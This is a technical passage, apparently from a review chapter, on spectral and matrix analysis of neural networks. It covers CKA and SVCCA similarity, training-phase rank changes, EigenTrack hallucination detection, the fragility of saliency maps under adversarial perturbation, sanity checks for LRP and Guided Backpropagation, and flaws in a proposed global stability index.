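If the columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are the left singular vectors kept in step 1, the correlations $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $U_X^\top U_Y$. The SVCCA score is their average.

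Raghu and colleagues compared layers during training with their final versions and found that layers near the input generally settled first. They also used the method to find directions shared by two image classifiers trained from different initial weights. Keeping only 25 such directions in a layer of 512 neurons gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

CCA takes no account of how much variance a direction has. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does. In its linear form it is

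$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},$$

where $u_i$ and $w_j$ are the left singular vectors of $X$ and $Y$, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the squared singular values. The score lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation doesn't change it.

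CKA and SVCCA can give very different scores for the same pair of layers. Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 100, and each also has 99 directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. CKA is $100^2/(100^2+99) = 0.99$, while SVCCA is 0.01, because it gives the shared direction the same weight as each of the 98 others it keeps.

To compare the methods, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks that differed only in their initial weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. This was true 99.3% of the time with CKA and at most 15.1% with SVCCA. The gap disappeared with transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well. CKA also revealed a problem in a very deep network, where more than half the layers closely resembled the last one. Classifiers trained on each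 layer's activations confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through.

### How CKA can mislead

Because CKA weights directions by variance, a few extreme points can control it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens if $Y$ is a copy of $X$ in which one point $x$ has moved very far away. The score approaches

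$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{\text{mean squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

With 10,000 points, a typical $x$ and $D = 100$, the limit is 0.001, even though 9,999 of the points are identical. In a real image network, the point had to move a long way before the score became low.

Davari and colleagues also trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, or turn the grid of scores into a picture of a Christmas tree or a sword. Accuracy was 85.9% before these changes and between 85.3% and 85.7% after drawing the pictures. In a network whose layers they had made to look alike, they found that training had moved part of one class far from the other points.

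These were deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say many applications may never encounter them. In language models, however, massive activations create extreme points without any manipulation, so a CKA score computed over all tokens could mainly reflect whether two models have massive activations on the same tokens. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models using only the last input token, which should avoid most of this problem.

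CKA can also miss changes that reduce a network's accuracy. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted principal components from representations and tested whether similarity scores tracked the resulting loss of accuracy. CKA performed poorly. Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, did better. But the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) found no measure that was consistently best at tracking network behavior.

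The choice of similarity measure affects the current debate over the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models develop increasingly similar representations as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores for the effects of width and depth and found that the evidence depends on whether one measures global or local similarity. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that global measures such as CKA give the hypothesis only limited support, while local measures, which compare each point's nearest neighbours, do support it.

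### How representations change during training

In a classifier, training can remove most of the variation from the last hidden layer. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho kept training image classifiers that had already fitted every training example. The activations for each class shrank towards that class's mean, and the class means became more nearly equal in distance from their common centre and in the angles between them. They called this neural collapse.

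With $K$ equally common classes, complete collapse leaves $K-1$ equal eigenvalues and makes all the others zero, so the effective rank for ten classes is 9. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 shared about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer. This is close to the predicted 9, although they did not test for collapse.

Neural collapse keeps the classes apart, unlike the rank collapse that attention can cause at initialisation. A low effective rank can therefore accompany either good classification or a failure to train.

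Language models cannot reach the same arrangement. Their classes are tokens, and Llama 3 8B has 128,256 of them but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured what happens instead. They tracked the last token's activations in the last layer of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The loss fell steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

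- **Collapse.** While the learning rate was warming up, the effective rank fell quickly, and the models produced repetitive text.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank then grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
- **Compression.** The variance became concentrated in fewer directions again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this phase.

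The phases also appeared in intermediate layers, and the OLMo-2 7B model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training. Massive activations probably do not explain the main result, because they mostly occur on early tokens and disappear near the last layer.

A small linear model reproduced all three phases when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. The common classes separate first. The rare ones must then reuse the existing directions, and the strongest directions grow fastest. Removing either condition eliminated the compression, as did replacing cross-entropy with squared error. This gives a plausible cause for the phases in language models, but the link between the phases and the models' abilities is only a correlation. Many other things change over the same training run, and no one has tested whether preventing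 compression would lower the TriviaQA score.

Li and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 model through post-training. Fine-tuning on example responses and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, both increased the effective rank. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers decreased it. Given 16 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, the model solved more problems after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before, but given 256 attempts, it solved fewer. A lower effective rank may therefore be associated with less varied solutions, although the evidence is limited to one model and one set of problems.

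### Detecting hallucinations

If a model's activations differ when it hallucinates, their spectrum could help detect hallucinations. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on this idea. At each generated token, it joins the activations of several layers into one vector and stacks the vectors from a sliding window of recent tokens into a matrix. It then computes 22 statistics from the eigenvalues of this matrix's covariance, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the spectrum's entropy and its distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network uses these statistics to estimate, as the text is generated, whether the response is a hallucination. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance of accuracy and speed.

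The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated response above a randomly chosen factual one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Detector | LLaMa 1B | LLaMa 3B | LLaMa 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| LapEigvals | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.871 |
| HaloScope | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
| INSIDE | 0.753 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
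| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.809 |

This test uses an unusual definition of hallucination. Ettori and colleagues gave each model a passage with either the question that belonged to it or an unrelated question written by another model. They labelled answers to the unrelated questions as hallucinated, and a language model checked the labels. A detector could therefore score well by detecting that the question does not fit the passage, even if it cannot detect false answers. The scores rose sharply within the first few generated tokens, which is as consistent with this explanation as with early detection of hallucinations. A better test would compare true and false answers to questions of the same kind.

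EigenTrack can also detect unfamiliar inputs. In this experiment, it had to distinguish legal questions, the unfamiliar inputs, from general ones. On LLaMa 7B it scored 0.924, compared with 0.921 for ODIN, an older method based on the model's output probabilities, and 0.920 for a simple cosine distance. EigenTrack was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of question and the other two methods were not, so a lead of 0.003 is no evidence that the spectrum adds anything at this model size. The lead over ODIN was larger for the smaller models.

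Ettori and colleagues' measurements do not clearly support their explanation that activations become more like random noise during hallucination. The spectra of hallucinated responses were closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law and had higher entropy, but their leading and median eigenvalues were also larger. Larger activations overall would raise both, so the detector may partly be measuring activation size. The Marchenko–Pastur law also assumes independent entries, whereas neighbouring tokens and layers have related activations even in ordinary text. In models with massive activations on punctuation, the top eigenvalue could depend on whether the window contains a full stop.

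No single statistic explains the detector's performance either. On LLaMa 7B, the best set of three statistics reached 0.789 and the worst 0.698, both well below the 0.894 of the full set.

### Variance and causal importance

In a thesis that includes EigenTrack, Ettori treats outlying eigenvalues of the activation covariance as carrying "causal information" and uses them to compress networks. But these eigenvalues measure only how much the activations vary along each direction. As with truncating weight matrices, a direction's effect on the output also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it.

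Li and colleagues tested the difference by removing principal components from language models. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
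| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Removing the 50 directions with the most variance made almost no difference, so the models did not need them for this task. The results for keeping only the top directions are harder to interpret, because ten directions out of thousands might be too few whichever ones are kept. A fair comparison would keep ten directions chosen at random.

The top directions may have been unnecessary partly because of the test's format. The model only has to rank four answers, so a direction that raises or lowers all four scores equally does not affect accuracy. Removing the same directions could do more damage when the model writes text freely. The number of directions a network needs also depends on the task. For Raghu and colleagues' image classifier, 25 were nearly enough, but it had only ten classes to distinguish, and they chose the directions by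 their agreement between two networks, not by variance alone.

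## Why feature attributions are unstable

Two images that look identical and get the same label from a network can receive very different feature attributions. Most attribution methods use the input Jacobian, so their stability depends on how fast the Jacobian changes with the input, which the network's second derivatives measure.

### The main methods in matrix terms

Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for one class. Its gradient $\nabla S(x)$ is one row of the input Jacobian, and gradient saliency uses that row as the explanation. The gradient can be misleading where $S$ has levelled off, because it is then zero even for the features that raised the score. Two common methods therefore average it over several inputs. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of $x$:

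$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla S(x+g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Integrated gradients averages along the straight path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, and multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline:

$$(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt.$$

These scores add up to $S(x)-S(\bar{x})$. A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies each $x_i$ by its derivative at $x$.

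Shapley values need no derivatives. Let $v(A)$ be the output when the features in a set $A$ keep their values and baseline values replace the rest. With $n$ features, the score of feature $i$ is its average effect when it joins the others in random order:

$$\sum_{A \not\ni i} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\Big].$$

With 20 features this takes about a million evaluations, so tools such as KernelSHAP evaluate only a sample of the sets. The table shows each method's attributions for $S = x_1x_2^2$ at the point $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline.

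| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.5$ | 1.25 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide this increase differently, so attribution methods can disagree even when each is stable.

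### The input Hessian

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out that a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x) \approx H_x\,\delta,$$

where $H_x$ is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $S$ with respect to the input. For a perturbation of a given length, the largest possible change is that length times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H_x$. In the example,

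$$H_x = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 3.24 and −1.24. A step of length 0.1 can therefore change the gradient, whose own length is 2.24, by about 0.32. An attacker who must keep the output constant can only move at right angles to the gradient, and the same step then changes it by only 0.13.

The Jacobian limits how much the output can change, which is separate from how much the explanation can change. If $S = w^\top x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the explanation never changes, however sensitive the output is. Conversely, dividing $S$ by 1,000 makes the Jacobian 1,000 times smaller but leaves the relative scores as unstable as before.

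For integrated gradients, the derivative of score $i$ with respect to another feature $x_j$ is

$$(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 t\,H_{ij}\big(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt.$$

The sensitivity of integrated gradients to the input depends on an average of the Hessian along the path from the baseline to the input, so curvature of opposite signs can cancel. That may be why Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest to attack of the three methods they tested.

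They also argue that high-dimensional inputs are especially vulnerable. For a score $g(w^\top x)$, changing every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes $w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1, this change can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, or $388\,\varepsilon$ for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. But the gradient of this model always points along $w$, so the attributions all change by the same factor and the normalised map stays the same. Changing the relative attributions requires at least two neurons with different weights.

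### Jumps in ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, so its input Hessian is zero inside a region and undefined on the boundaries. The gradient changes only in jumps, when the input crosses a boundary. Over a finite step, the total change in the gradient is the sum of these jumps. In a network with many closely packed regions, this sum takes the place of $H_x\delta$.

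The function $S = x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which equals the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, has one such boundary. The output is 1.01 at both points in the table.

| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01 |
| Gradient with softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 |
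| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Integrated gradients does not help here, because the whole path from the baseline lies on one side of the boundary. Softplus is a smooth replacement for ReLU,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right),$$

whose second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. A smaller $\beta$ spreads the jump over a wider range of inputs.

For the last two methods, a small Jacobian does limit the absolute change in the scores. If the gradient is never longer than $L$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the exact SmoothGrad average by at most about $0.8\,L\|\delta\|/\sigma$, and each Shapley value with a fixed baseline by at most $2L\|\delta\|$. But estimating the scores by sampling adds further instability. With 50 noisy copies, each SmoothGrad score in the example has a random error of about 0.07, more than the difference between the two columns.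 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists sampling variance among the weaknesses of KernelSHAP and warns that Shapley methods can evaluate the network on implausible inputs when they replace features.

### Attacks that leave the prediction unchanged

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the explanations of 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They searched for the perturbation that changed the attribution scores most while preserving the predicted label and changing each pixel value by at most a fixed amount. They replaced ReLU with softplus during the search to get usable second derivatives, then tested the perturbations on the original network. In a picture of a lorry, one attack moved the highest scores to the cloud above it.

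Even randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods tested.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. They minimised

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h^{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2,$$

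where $h$ is the explanation and $g$ the network's full output. In one case, a barely altered photograph of a dog received the explanation map of a cat. The attack worked on all six methods they tried, with 100 images for each, and no classification changed.

The inputs that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. How much the surface bends depends on the input Hessian along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. For a given Hessian, a smaller gradient therefore makes the direction of the saliency map less stable. In a softplus network whose gradient does not become too small, the bending is at most proportional to the softplus parameter $\beta$.

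This suggests that the problem can be remedied without retraining by keeping the ReLU network for predictions and computing the explanation with softplus and a $\beta$ of about 1. The smoothed maps recovered the original explanations and were harder to attack directly. Each map requires one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. However, a smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

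An attack can succeed even when the attribution method makes no error. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and perturbed inputs, and that the network itself changes quickly between them. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, and call for a measure that separates the method's weaknesses from the network's.

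An attacker who controls the model can change its attributions without changing the input. If every real input has $x_2=0$, the scores $x_1$ and $x_1+100x_2$ agree on all the data, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,100)$. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows more generally that a model's outputs on the data do not determine its derivatives in directions that leave the data, so a developer can choose those derivatives to hide what the model relies on.

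### How far defences have got

Training can also make the network itself smoother. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) proved that if the Frobenius norm of the input Hessian never exceeds $H^*$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most $H^*\|\delta\|$. They bounded $H^*$ by products of the layers' weight norms and the largest derivatives of the activation function. This bound is probably very loose, but it suggests using weight decay and softplus. A third method is to penalise the Hessian norm directly, estimating $\|H_x\|_F^2$ by averaging $\|H_xv\|^2$ over random Gaussian vectors $v$.

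The table gives the average correlation between explanations of CIFAR-10 images before and after adding random noise, with and without all three measures.

| Method | Ordinary network | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

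Moderate weight decay also improved accuracy, but each of the three measures reduced it when applied strongly. The noise was random, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the network would resist a deliberate attack.

A smaller Hessian may not protect the ranking of the features, which is often what people read from a saliency map. According to *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), the ranking depends on the gaps between scores as well as on the Hessian. For example, halving $S$ halves both the Hessian and every gap, so the ranking is as easy to change as before.

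One study measured the share of top features that stayed at the top under attacks aimed directly at the ranking. Penalising the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian raised this share from 87.6% to 91.2% on one tabular dataset, but lowered it from 83.0% to 76.3% and from 84.2% to 82.1% on two others. These mixed results count against any claim that a single spectral scale controls attribution robustness. Using softplus gave shares of 95% or more on the same data.

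Chen and colleagues proposed a training penalty that also widens the gaps. On a dataset of graphs, the share was 46% with ordinary training, 58% with a Hessian penalty alone, and 72% with both terms. On CIFAR-10, the Hessian penalty alone did slightly better than the combination (77% against 75%), so the benefit of the gap term varies between datasets.

None of these training methods guarantees that a particular pixel will keep its place. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such guarantees for any attribution method. They add Gaussian noise to the image many times and record how often each pixel is among the top $K$%. If a pixel gets the same answer with probability above $\tau$, its place in the smoothed map cannot change within a distance of

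$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise the method gives no answer for that pixel. Across 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet models, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and RISE, which masks random parts of the image, gave the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness.

These guarantees cover only small perturbations. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is 0.10 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image by a distance of 12. Extending the guarantee to that distance at the same $\tau$ would require noise with a standard deviation of 18, which would completely obscure the image.

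### Why some stable maps ignore the class

LRP looks very stable in both of these comparisons, but a method can also be stable because it ignores much of the network. LRP starts from the chosen class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Under one common rule, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{ij}^+$ is its weight to neuron $j$ in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero, and $R_j$ is the share that neuron $j$ received. Each layer thus multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and the final map is $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_L\,e_c$, where the vector $e_c$ selects the class.

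Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that under mild conditions a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix $c\,\gamma^\top$. Multiplying this by any vector gives a multiple of $c$, so after normalisation every class has the same map. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone, each further matrix replaces them with positive combinations of themselves, and the cone narrows to a single direction. If every layer has the matrix

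$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

one layer gives the two classes maps of $(0.70, 0.30)$ and $(0.40, 0.60)$. After five layers they are $(0.572, 0.428)$ and $(0.570, 0.430)$.

The ordinary gradient is also a product of matrices, but these matrices have entries of both signs, which can cancel. Products of random Gaussian matrices also approach rank one, but only when the number of layers is at least comparable to the width, which is rare in practice.

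To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the starting vector with each of two random vectors and compared the resulting maps on two ImageNet classifiers. Under most modified backpropagation rules, the two maps had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For a picture of a cat and a dog, LRP's maps for the two classes were almost identical.

DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, was the only modified rule that avoided the problem. It lets positive and negative contributions mix. When the researchers removed this mixing, its maps converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative values cause the convergence. Guided Backpropagation failed the same tests, although the proof does not cover it because it sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU and so is not a fixed matrix product.

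### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already found the problem in Guided Backpropagation by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checking whether the explanations changed. The maps from gradient saliency changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which scores regions using the last convolutional layer. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

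Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in that experiment's code. In the corrected version, the maps changed once the early layers were randomized but remained insensitive to the later layers. The rank-one result explains the same insensitivity in LRP. A new output layer changes the vector at the end of the product, which can alter the map's scale or sign but hardly affects its pattern.

How sensitive integrated gradients appears to a network's weights depends on whether the comparison keeps the attributions' signs. Its maps still looked like the bird in the photo after several blocks of the network were randomized, because multiplying by the input preserves the image's outline. The maps stayed similar to the originals when compared by absolute value, but their rank correlation fell to zero almost at once when signs were kept.

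Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can determine the result of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so saliency maps for trained and random networks may both highlight it. They paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only one of the two. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

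This result is compatible with the rank-one argument, because training on the new task also changed the early layers, which affect Guided Backpropagation's output. A sharper test is to keep the network fixed and compare the attributions for two classes in the same image, as in the cat and dog example.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of unrelated random values, which explain nothing, score close to the best possible on the test's usual similarity measure. They also point out that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the later layers become random, because those layers cannot make the output depend on something the early layers do not respond to, such as a patch of plain grass.

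In their own experiments, the ranking of methods reversed when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how much the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, possibly because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A map that highlights that object covers regions that matter to the prediction, even if the map would look the same for every other class.

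## A single stability index for networks and their explanations

Different matrices limit different kinds of instability. The input Jacobian limits how fast the output can change, the input Hessian limits how fast a gradient attribution can change, and the Hessian of the loss limits the learning rate. In February 2026 Ronald Katende proposed one number to control all of them. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* calls it the Global Matrix Stability Index and defines it as

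$$\mathfrak{S} = \sup_{(x,y)} \max\left\{\|J(x)\|_2,\ \|J_\theta(x)\|_2,\ \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(K)},\ \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H(x,y))}\right\}.$$

The supremum is the largest value over the data. $J(x)$ and $J_\theta(x)$ are the input and parameter Jacobians at one input, $K$ is the NTK on a sample of inputs, and $H(x,y)$ is the Hessian of the loss on one example.

Take $f(x) = wx$ with $w=3$, inputs between −1 and 1, and squared-error loss. The input derivative is 3. The parameter derivative is $x$ and the Hessian is $x^2$, so neither exceeds 1. The top eigenvalue of $K$ is the sum of $x^2$ over the sample. For the inputs 1, −1 and 0.5, this eigenvalue is 2.25 and its square root is 1.5, so the index is 3. For 100 inputs that all equal 1 or −1, the eigenvalue is 100 and the index rises to 10, although the network is the same. Comparing two networks by this index therefore requires samples of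 the same size.

The units of the input matter too. If a network takes pixel values from 0 to 255 and first divides them by 255, its input Jacobian is 255 times smaller than if it took values from 0 to 1. The other three quantities stay the same.

### Testing the theorem

According to Katende's main theorem, a finite index has four consequences, with a constant $C$ that depends only on the loss and the range of the data:

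1. Between inputs $x$ and $x'$, the output changes by at most $C\,\mathfrak{S}\,\|x-x'\|$.
2. The same bound applies to any attribution that is a Lipschitz function of the input Jacobian.
3. The condition number of $K$ is at most $C\,\mathfrak{S}^2$ for every finite sample.
4. The curvature of the loss on each example is at most $C\,\mathfrak{S}^2$, so gradient descent is locally stable at learning rates below $2/(C\,\mathfrak{S}^2)$.

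The bound on outputs holds as long as the supremum covers the whole line from $x$ to $x'$, because the change in output is the integral of the Jacobian along that line. Covering only the data points is not enough, because a classifier can be flat around two clusters of data and steep between them. Its Jacobian is then zero at every data point, even though its outputs differ between the clusters.

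The curvature bound also holds, since the index includes the curvature by definition. But the learning rate it guarantees can be far too small. For a network with one output and squared error averaged over $n$ examples, the top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix is $\lambda_{\max}(K)/n$, whereas $\mathfrak{S}^2$ is at least $\lambda_{\max}(K)$. With 1,000 examples and a Hessian close to the Gauss–Newton matrix, the guaranteed learning rate is at least 1,000 times smaller than necessary.

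The bound on attributions fails for a single neuron. Let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $w=1$, inputs between −1 and 1, squared error with labels from 0 to 1, and an NTK sample of one input. None of the four quantities exceeds 1. But the gradient with respect to the input is 0 at $x=-0.001$ and 1 at $x=0.001$, so the bound would need a constant of at least 500. The required constant grows without limit as the two inputs move closer to 0 from opposite sides.

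The theorem still fails when the neuron is smooth. With softplus at $\beta=1{,}000$ in place of ReLU, the index stays at about 1, while the gradient near zero changes at a rate of $\beta/4=250$. Katende's proof applies its argument for outputs to attributions. That argument integrates a derivative, and the derivative of a gradient is the input Hessian, but the only Hessian in the index is with respect to the parameters.

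The bound on the condition number of the NTK fails for a simpler reason. A condition number is at least 1 and stays the same if we multiply all the outputs by a constant, whereas shrinking the outputs makes $\mathfrak{S}^2$ as small as we like. Nearly identical inputs cause a further problem. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, work out the case of two inputs of length 1 and a very wide network. Up to a constant factor, the kernel is

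$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\varphi \\ \cos\varphi & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two parameter gradients. Its eigenvalues are $1+\cos\varphi$ and $1-\cos\varphi$. The larger never exceeds 2, but the condition number is about 400 at $\varphi=0.1$ radians and 40,000 at 0.01. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) proves a related result for larger samples and wide two-layer networks: with high probability, the smallest eigenvalue is at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs.

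A bound on the condition number therefore needs a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, which the index does not provide. Katende's proof gets one by assuming "nondegeneracy of parameter Jacobians", a condition missing from the theorem. The proof also introduces a factor of $n$, the sample size, that is missing from the final result.

### Entropy and average sensitivity

The index describes the worst case. For typical perturbations, Katende proposes a bound based on the spectral entropy $H_S$ of the input Jacobian. If $\delta$ is a random perturbation with no preferred direction and an average squared length of $\varepsilon^2$, the claim is that

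$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2 \le C\,\varepsilon^2\, e^{H_S},$$

where $C$ depends only on the number of outputs. This cannot be right, because doubling $f$ multiplies the left side by four and leaves the right side unchanged.

A correct version is easy to derive. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, show that for small random perturbations the average squared change in the output is the variance of each input component times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. That sum equals $\sum_k\sigma_k^2$. With $d$ input components, each has variance $\varepsilon^2/d$, so the average is

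$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

Let $\sigma_1$ be the largest singular value and $p_k$ the shares that define the entropy. No singular value exceeds $\sigma_1$, and no share exceeds $p_1$, so

$$\sum_k\sigma_k^2 \le \sigma_1\sum_k\sigma_k = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{p_1}, \qquad H_S = \sum_k p_k\ln\frac{1}{p_k} \ge \ln\frac{1}{p_1}.$$

Combining the two gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2 \lesssim \frac{\varepsilon^2}{d}\,\sigma_1^2\, e^{H_S}.$$

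For the matrix $W$ from the first section, with singular values 6.71 and 2.24, the exact average is $25\varepsilon^2$, the repaired bound is $39.5\varepsilon^2$, and the worst case is $45\varepsilon^2$.

The repaired bound is valid but not very useful, because the stable rank, $\sum_k\sigma_k^2/\sigma_1^2$, gives the average exactly and is no harder to compute. Much of the gap between typical and worst-case sensitivity also has little to do with entropy. A classifier with 10 outputs and 3,072 input values has an effective rank of at most 10, so random noise mostly points in directions that don't affect its output, and its average squared change is at most about 0.3% of the worst case whatever its entropy.

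Katende concludes that concentrated spectra make a network less sensitive. This depends on what stays fixed as the spectrum becomes more concentrated. The table compares four Jacobians with four input dimensions and $\varepsilon=1$.

| Held fixed | Singular values | Effective rank | Average squared change | Largest squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
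| Largest value | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.21 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sum of squares | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Sum | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.42 | 3.43 | 13.69 |

Concentrating the singular values lowers the average sensitivity if the largest one is fixed and raises it if their sum is fixed. Katende's proof wrongly treats the squared sum as a constant, and in that case lower entropy tends to make the network more sensitive.

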